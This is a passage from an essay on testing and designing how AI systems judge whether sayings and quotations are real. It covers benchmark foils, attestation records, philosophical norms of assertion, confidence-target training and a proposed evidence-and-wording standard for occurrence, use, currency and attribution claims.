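The foils should also vary in difficulty. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* describes 200 invented names for bacteria, ranging from "Crimson Horizon", which no taxonomist would accept, to *Luminaricella splendens*, which follows the naming rules. A tester could grade invented sayings in a similar way, from a random string of words to a real proverb with one word changed. Scores at each level of difficulty would show where a model starts to fail, whereas a single average depends on how many easy foils the tester included.

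The choice of real items matters just as much. In Jung and Gonen's test, models' abstention rates on invented items correlated strongly with their rates on rare real items (0.78) and much less with their rates on common ones (0.31). A test that set the badger sentence against "A stitch in time saves nine" would mostly measure whether the model can tell famous sayings from unfamiliar ones. To find out whether it can tell real sayings from invented ones, the tester needs obscure but well-documented proverbs, and invented ones that match them in length, form and subject.

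### A record for every item

Most of these benchmarks label each item simply as real or not. A test built on attestation would also keep the evidence for each label, so that other people could check it and change it if necessary. For every item, the tester would record:

- **The claim.** The exact words, and whether the question is about occurrence, use, currency or attribution. A currency claim also needs a group of speakers.
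- **The evidence.** Dated passages that a reader can open, with a note on whether each writer uses the expression or only mentions it, and on which passages are independent.
- **The search.** Which collections the tester searched, for which wordings, and a rough estimate of the coverage.
- **The dates.** When the tester last checked, and the date for which the label holds.

Under this scheme, the same words can have different correct answers:

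| Words and claim | Evidence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "You can't lick a badger twice" has appeared in writing | Jenner's post of April 2025 | Yes |
| "You can't lick a badger twice" was an established English idiom when Jenner posted it | Jenner made it up | No |
| Gladstone said "Justice delayed is justice denied" | Newspaper reports of his speech of 16 March 1868 | Yes |
| Mark Twain said "Golf is a good walk spoiled" | No known source credits him before 1948, and people credited others while he was alive | Probably not |

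If the tester labeled the badger sentence simply as real or fake, they would mark some correct answers wrong. The tester can use the dates to see which answers to update if English speakers adopt the saying.

The tester would ask about each item in several ways, including "Is this real?", "Is this fake?" and "What does this mean?", and would let the model say that it doesn't know. The tester would then report how often the model accepted, rejected or abstained, with separate figures for real items and fake ones. Readers could then decide for themselves how bad each kind of error is, and "I don't know" would not get the same score as a wrong answer, as it commonly does.

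Testers should test each system in the form people use. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often do better on the study's invented terms, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect less benefit for rare terms and in languages other than English, where searches often miss real items too. If search makes a system reject more invented items, the tester has to check whether it also rejects more real sayings from small places.

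A foil stops being useful once people write about it, as they did about the badger sentence. HalluLens avoids this by generating new foils for each evaluation. A test of sayings could do the same, but somebody would have to search for each new foil and record the result.

Some items will have too little evidence for any label. The quotation about Minnesota that Jon Wiener had saved was presumably somebody's words, but neither he nor three chatbots found the source. A tester would do better to keep such items in a separate group than to leave them out, because people often ask about quotations like this one. The tester would then give credit only to answers that say the source is unknown and accurately describe what the system searched.

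## Whether the rules of attestation should govern AI answers

A tester can keep a dated record for every saying in a test and mark down any system that vouches for a saying without evidence. It is less obvious that an AI system answering an ordinary question should have to follow the same rules. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. An existence claim invites people to rely on there being real instances of the expression.
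2. A speaker should make such a claim only with suitable evidence.
3. The rules of attestation say what evidence is suitable.
4. AI systems can apply those rules.

If all four premises are true, AI systems should assert that a phrase or quotation exists only when their evidence satisfies the rules of attestation. The argument seems right in outline, but the third premise needs the most revision, because editors wrote many of the rules to decide what goes into a dictionary.

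### What an answer invites people to rely on

Some philosophers of testimony think that to tell someone something, such as that the ice cream shop is open, is to invite them to trust you about it. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, describes the speaker as taking responsibility for the truth of the statement. An answer that begins "This idiom means" seems to offer the same kind of assurance, and a reader may then use the phrase in a letter and expect the recipient to know it.

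People seldom click through to the sources of such answers. Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). When a page had an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it in 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one. Some may have wanted only a rough idea, so the figures don't show that they believed what they read. People who do check answers can do it badly. In the experiment behind *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some people checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

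A skeptic could reply that a language model can't invite anybody to do anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and if the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think a model that engineers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first condition but fails the second. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also reserves the word "assertion" for one way of passing on knowledge, while allowing that AI systems may pass it on in another way.

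The premise doesn't depend on who is right about this, because the company that puts the answer at the top of a results page can be sanctioned. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

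Relying on a statement doesn't require a personal assurance either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the case of Evelyn, who overhears your friend telling you about the ice cream shop. Your friend hasn't assured Evelyn of anything, but Evelyn seems to have as good a reason as you do to believe it. A person reading a chatbot's answer may be in the same position, and would still be worse off if no evidence supported the answer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) judges AI outputs by whether evidence supports them, without attributing a mind to the system. One of its examples is a model's statement that a package will arrive on Tuesday, generated without access to the tracking data. Calling the badger sentence an idiom was the same kind of mistake.

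### How much evidence a speaker needs

Philosophers have proposed several rules for when a person may assert something. The entry on assertion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three main ones: assert only what you know, only what is true, or only what you have proper justification for. These rules can conflict when the claim is that a word or phrase exists. A reader who looked up *dord* in Webster's in 1935 and told a friend that it was a term for density followed the justification rule but broke the other two, because the claim was false. Defenders of the knowledge rule often say that such a speaker has a good excuse. An AI system that endorses a proverb with no evidence, and is right only because people in one fishing town happen to say it, satisfies only the truth rule.

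The justification rule is the most useful of the three for designing an AI system, because a system can check its evidence before it answers but has no separate way to check whether the answer is true. Some versions of the rule also don't require the speaker to believe what she says. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism but tells her class that humans evolved because she recognizes that the scientific evidence is stronger. If Stella may properly say this, people can hold an AI system to a standard of evidence without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

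High probability may not be enough, however. Someone who knows only that a lottery has a million tickets seems to lack the grounds to tell a ticket holder "Your ticket did not win", even though that is very likely true. Similarly, if 99 percent of the phrases people looked up were established idioms, a program that called every phrase an idiom would be right 99 percent of the time without having evidence about any particular phrase. It would also be wrong about every invented phrase. Some philosophers think the lottery statement is acceptable, but the program is no use to anyone who wants to know whether a particular saying is real.

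People can have evidence that an idiom exists without presenting it, so the fact that they often vouch for idioms without citing anything doesn't show that evidence is unnecessary. No English speaker needs three dated quotations before explaining "give up the ghost". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* notes that "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to an assertion, and a speaker who retreats to "I think so" has replaced the claim with a weaker one. Someone who has explained "give up the ghost" can answer that they have heard many unconnected people use it, and the listener can easily ask someone else.

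A language model's recognition of a very common idiom can serve a similar purpose if engineers have measured how often it is wrong. It can't do so for a phrase the model has merely interpreted.

### Which rules carry over from dictionaries

Wiktionary usually gives a word an entry if it has three independent uses spanning a year. The aim, according to its criteria for inclusion, is to cover terms that somebody is likely to run across and want to look up. The requirements change with the editors' purposes. Quotations for a brand name have to span three years. People who want to include a derogatory term have only two weeks to produce the evidence. A single use is enough to put a word from most constructed languages in an appendix. None of these differences depends on whether people use the word.

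An AI system that treated the threshold as a test of existence would therefore make bad mistakes, such as doubting that *wealsman* was ever used even when it had the line from *Coriolanus*. One good instance proves that a word or phrase was used, and further instances mainly protect against a misprint or a misreading.

The questions editors ask about each passage also apply to AI answers: whether the writer used the expression to mean something, when they used it, whether they copied it from another source on the list, and whether somebody else can open the page. The answers bear directly on whether a claim that the expression exists is true. The number of instances matters mostly for claims that an expression is in current use, which are partly claims about how many people use it. Even for those claims, three instances would be far too few to call something a common English saying.

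A single instance can also leave the meaning in doubt. In Wiktionary's *Attestation of extinct languages* (2010), a discussion of whether one instance should be enough for extinct languages, an editor asked how anybody could know what a word meant from a single use. The discussion also includes the suggestion that words of unknown meaning might be better left out. An AI system can instead report, for example, that a writer used a phrase in 1931, and offer the meaning as a guess from context.

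### Sayings with little written evidence

A rule that requires written evidence favors people who write a lot. Most of the world's proverbs may never have been printed, and an AI system that followed the rule strictly would repeatedly tell people who use these proverbs that it couldn't confirm them. Wiktionary relaxes its test for thinly documented languages for this reason, but its editors argued about how far to go. One pointed out that all the known words of Dacian, an ancient language, come from Roman sources, so refusing to count mentions of a word, as opposed to uses, would exclude the whole language, while an opponent called accepting mentions "guesswork".

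The editors tried the rule on two lines by the medieval poet Marie de France, which give the French word for a nightingale and then the English one, *nihtegale*. Marie mentions the English word rather than using it, but the lines are still decent evidence that English speakers used it, since a poet explaining a bird's name has little reason to invent one. The editors also found other evidence for the word. A mention is stronger evidence when the person making it was in a position to know, and an AI system should be able to take this into account. A traveler's word list from 1850 and an anonymous list of idioms from 2025 are both collections of mentions, but they don't deserve the same trust.

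The most important repair is to stop treating a lack of evidence as grounds for denial. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) lets an AI system assert a claim, deny it, or return "Undetermined", and requires evidence for a denial as well as for an assertion. This would prevent a system from telling a woman that her grandfather's saying doesn't exist. The treatment would still be unequal, because the system would usually confirm English speakers' sayings but tell speakers of small languages that it didn't know.

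The system can reduce this gap by treating the woman's own account as evidence. Philosophers disagree about when people may believe what others tell them. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt, while reductionists require a positive reason to think the speaker reliable. An AI system often knows nothing about the person asking, and some users will invent a grandfather to test it. But it can say "If your grandfather used it that way, that's what he meant by it", which is useful to the woman and true whichever view is right. Her account alone wouldn't support telling the next user that the saying is common in her town.

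### The cost of looking

AI systems answer in seconds, while researchers may spend hours on one quotation and have subscriptions to archives that an AI system can't open. It seems unreasonable to demand the same evidence from both.

Much of this effort is avoidable, because not every familiar idiom needs a search. Suppose people ask about 1,000 phrases, a model firmly recognizes 900 of them, and 891 of those are established. Searching for only the other 100 would take a tenth of the effort of searching for all 1,000. Searching for the 900 as well could prevent at most nine false endorsements, which may not be worth the delay if the users are only curious.

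An AI system can't search a closed archive, however much time it has. That is a reason to claim less about whether a quotation exists. The system can still help by naming the archive most likely to hold the original and explaining that it couldn't search there.

A more serious doubt about the fourth premise is that systems may not apply the rules even when they can. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search doesn't settle a question, tests that give no credit for abstaining still reward a guess. Engineers could therefore give a system excellent search tools and still train it to ignore a search that finds nothing.

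### Evidence for every claim

The strictest standard requires a system to show its evidence every time. Jülich defends a version in which a system may give a flat yes or no only with a "certificate", a statement of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that you justify saying something exists by producing an example, and justify saying nothing of the kind exists by showing that any example would lead to a contradiction.

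The rules of attestation work very well for claims that a phrase has occurred, because producing the page proves that the words appeared. A denial is hard to support, because almost nobody can show that a phrase has never occurred, except in a complete register or a text of limited length.

In Jülich's main example, somebody asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Suppose the certificate relies on a committee's conclusion that somebody paid to get a better lease. A citizen who reads it can agree with the committee but object to the $500,000 threshold for calling corruption "serious". A certificate for a claim that a saying is "common" would similarly have to state how many speakers, and which ones, must use it to make it common, and a reader could disagree with that standard.

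The attestation standard works best when somebody intends to check the answer. A newspaper's fact-checker needs it, and no measure of a system's average accuracy can replace it. It works poorly for ordinary questions, because a system would have to either run a search before explaining "give up the ghost" or decline to call it an idiom. Jülich avoids this problem by applying the rule only in high-stakes domains, where answers can affect things like public debate, health, liberty or legal status. The rule then covers a quotation from a candidate shortly before an election, but very few proverbs.

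It is also unclear how much certificates help people who don't intend to check. Jülich cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources didn't make participants significantly more likely to verify an answer. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues review, however, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. This is worrying because the AI Overviews about invented idioms consisted largely of fluent explanations.

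### Calibrated confidence from memory

A cheaper standard lets the system answer from memory whenever it is confident enough. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the required confidence, *t*, in the question itself, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, one point for a right one and zero for "I don't know". If the system has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

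*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A system that is 95 percent sure should expect to gain half a point by answering, and one that is 80 percent sure should expect to lose a point.

Training a model to follow such instructions has proved difficult. In an earlier attempt, the model's error rate hardly changed with the confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure mainly to a step in the training method. The method scores several attempts at the same question, then divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores. If six of eight attempts abstain and two are wrong, each wrong attempt gets an adjusted score of −1.73, whether the penalty for an error was 1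 point or 9. The model therefore gets little information about the size of the penalty. Without the division, the adjusted score would be −0.75 for a 1-point penalty and −6.75 for a 9-point penalty.

The team removed the division and limited the largest penalties in the later stages of training. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model declined to answer rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The model had clearly learned to respond to the instruction, but its accuracy still fell short of the 90 percent requested, and the test questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, not sayings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a similar partial success in Gemma 27B, which took an instructed threshold into account but gave its own confidence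 too little weight.

Calibrated memory works best for common idioms in languages with plenty of written text. It is fast and doesn't require a citation for something everybody knows. Its main weakness is that nobody outside the system can inspect it. A reader who sees a confidence estimate of 95 percent can't find out what it is based on, or tell which of twenty such answers is wrong.

Average accuracy can also hide much worse performance for some users. If one question in ten concerned a regional saying, a system that was right about 99 percent of the standard sayings and only 59 percent of the regional ones would still be right 95 percent of the time overall. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an attribution is correct when people have copied it for decades. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that models will preserve patterns of use more consistently than they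 preserve the identity of a source or its exact words. If so, the same level of confidence should count for less when the question is who said something.

### A standard that rises with the claim and the stakes

Most people already adjust their standards for assertion to the situation. Suppose you serve a friend a curry you froze a month ago, and you remember, though not with certainty, making it for a vegan dinner. You can reasonably say "There's no cheese in this" if your friend mildly dislikes cheese, but not if your friend has a deadly allergy to lactose. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has proposed a rule under which the standard a speaker must meet depends partly on the interests of the people in the conversation and partly on how good they can expect information on the subject to be. The second condition suits claims that something exists, because people can expect excellent information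 about a federal court decision and very little about a family catchphrase. They will therefore assume that a confident answer about the decision rests on better evidence than an equally confident answer about the catchphrase.

Under a rising standard, an AI could rely on memory to tell a curious person that a very common idiom is common. To claim that a phrase has been used, it would need a passage showing the use. To attribute words to a speaker, it would need a source that connects the two, and to supply a quotation for a newspaper or a court, it would need a source that the user can open. This standard combines the strengths of the other two, and the AI would do most of its searching where mistakes are likely or serious.

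The system often can't determine what the stakes are. A person who types a phrase and the word "meaning" might be bored, learning English or writing a eulogy. A company could also save money by classifying nearly every question as low-stakes. It would be safer to set the minimum evidence by the type of claim, which the system can identify in its own answer, and to raise that minimum when the user mentions a purpose such as publication.

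Some philosophers would object to letting the standard for assertion vary at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes John Turri's alternative, in which conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing are different acts that require different degrees of credibility, and assertion always requires knowledge. This suggests that when an AI system has weaker evidence, it should weaken its claim instead of making the same flat assertion.

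Weaker sentences also have a drawback. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, argues that the further a statement falls short of assertion, the more work the hearer has to do to gain knowledge from it. "This may be a saying" leaves readers to find out whether it is, and very few will, so a hedge should tell them what is missing. The review by Blanchard and colleagues supports this. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students took its diagnostic advice, but explicit statements that no source data existed have changed people's behavior in the small amount of research so far.

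### Evidence and wording for the four claims

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific claims. A single laboratory test and a replication at several sites are both evidence, but they "do not license the same language", so a system should make the strongest claim its evidence supports. The table applies this rule to claims that a phrase or quotation exists. It is a proposal that follows from the argument above, and no one has adopted it as a standard.

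| Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording when the evidence is there | Wording when it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | One passage or recording that other people can inspect | "These words appear in [source and date]." | "I searched [collections] for this wording and didn't find it." |
| Use | One such passage in which somebody uses the expression to convey its meaning | "[Name] used it in [year], apparently to mean…" | "I found people discussing this phrase, but nobody using it." |
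| Currency | Independent uses from the group and period in question, in numbers that suit the group's size. For very common expressions, reliable recognition by a model with a measured error rate | "This is a common saying among [group]." | "I don't know of an established saying with this wording. It could mean…" |
| Attribution | The speaker's own work, or a reliable record that connects the words to the speaker | "[Name] wrote this in [work and date]." | "People often credit this to [name], but I haven't found a source that shows [name] said it." |

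A system may say "I searched" or "I found" only if it ran a search. If it answered from memory, it should say "I don't recall" or "I don't know of". None of the wordings in the last column amounts to a denial that the expression exists. A denial would need separate evidence, such as a complete text that doesn't contain the words, or a search with very high coverage for that claim.

The figures for currency, meaning how widely a phrase is used, are deliberately vague. A fixed number would be easier for software to apply, but a phrase used only in one village could never reach a number large enough for English.

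### Four sayings under the proposal

"Give up the ghost" is the easiest case. A system can explain from memory that it is a common English idiom meaning to die or, of a machine, to stop working. A citation would add little for somebody who only wants the meaning. If the same person asks who used it first, they are asking about attribution, and the system has to search or say that it hasn't searched.

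On the day somebody invents a proverb such as "Never iron a wet goose," the system neither recognizes it nor finds it anywhere. It says that it doesn't know of an established saying with this wording, and may add that it could be a warning against rushing a job. A year later, when ten web pages contain the phrase but only a newspaper column uses it, a good answer would be "Several websites explain this phrase, but they seem to have copied one another, and I found only one person using it."

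The rare dialect saying is the hardest of the four. In the earlier example, people in a fishing town say "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" about handsome boats that are no use in a storm, and a woman there heard it from her grandfather. The system finds no record of the saying, so it tells her that, offers a guess and asks how he used it. If a local museum later put its old interviews online, and in one from 1974 a net-mender said the sentence about a neighbor's yacht, that one recording would establish the use claim and support the meaning.

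The grandfather's and the net-mender's uses of the saying count as independent even if one man learned it from the other, because each chose which boat to apply it to. Two speakers are a reasonable start in a town of 800 people, though they would be negligible evidence for a national proverb. The system could tell the woman that at least one other person from the town used the saying in her grandfather's sense. It should wait for more evidence before telling anyone that the saying is common there.

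An AI asked about "Well-behaved women seldom make history" has to establish both that the saying exists and who said it. It can probably confirm from memory that the saying is well known, but memory is much less reliable for the name, because the AI may have read the sentence next to Marilyn Monroe's name many times. Under the proposal, the AI has to look for a source before naming anyone, and a search leads to Laurel Thatcher Ulrich's article of the 1970s. The AI can then say that Ulrich wrote the sentence and that it has found no evidence that Monroe said it. Monroe died in 1962, so she could only have said it first if the remark had gone unrecorded for years.

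If the article is behind a paywall, the system should say that a Harvard publication places the sentence in Ulrich's article, much as Shapiro writes "Quoted in" when he lacks the original. This is enough for somebody deciding whether to buy the T-shirt, but a biographer of Monroe should read the article itself.
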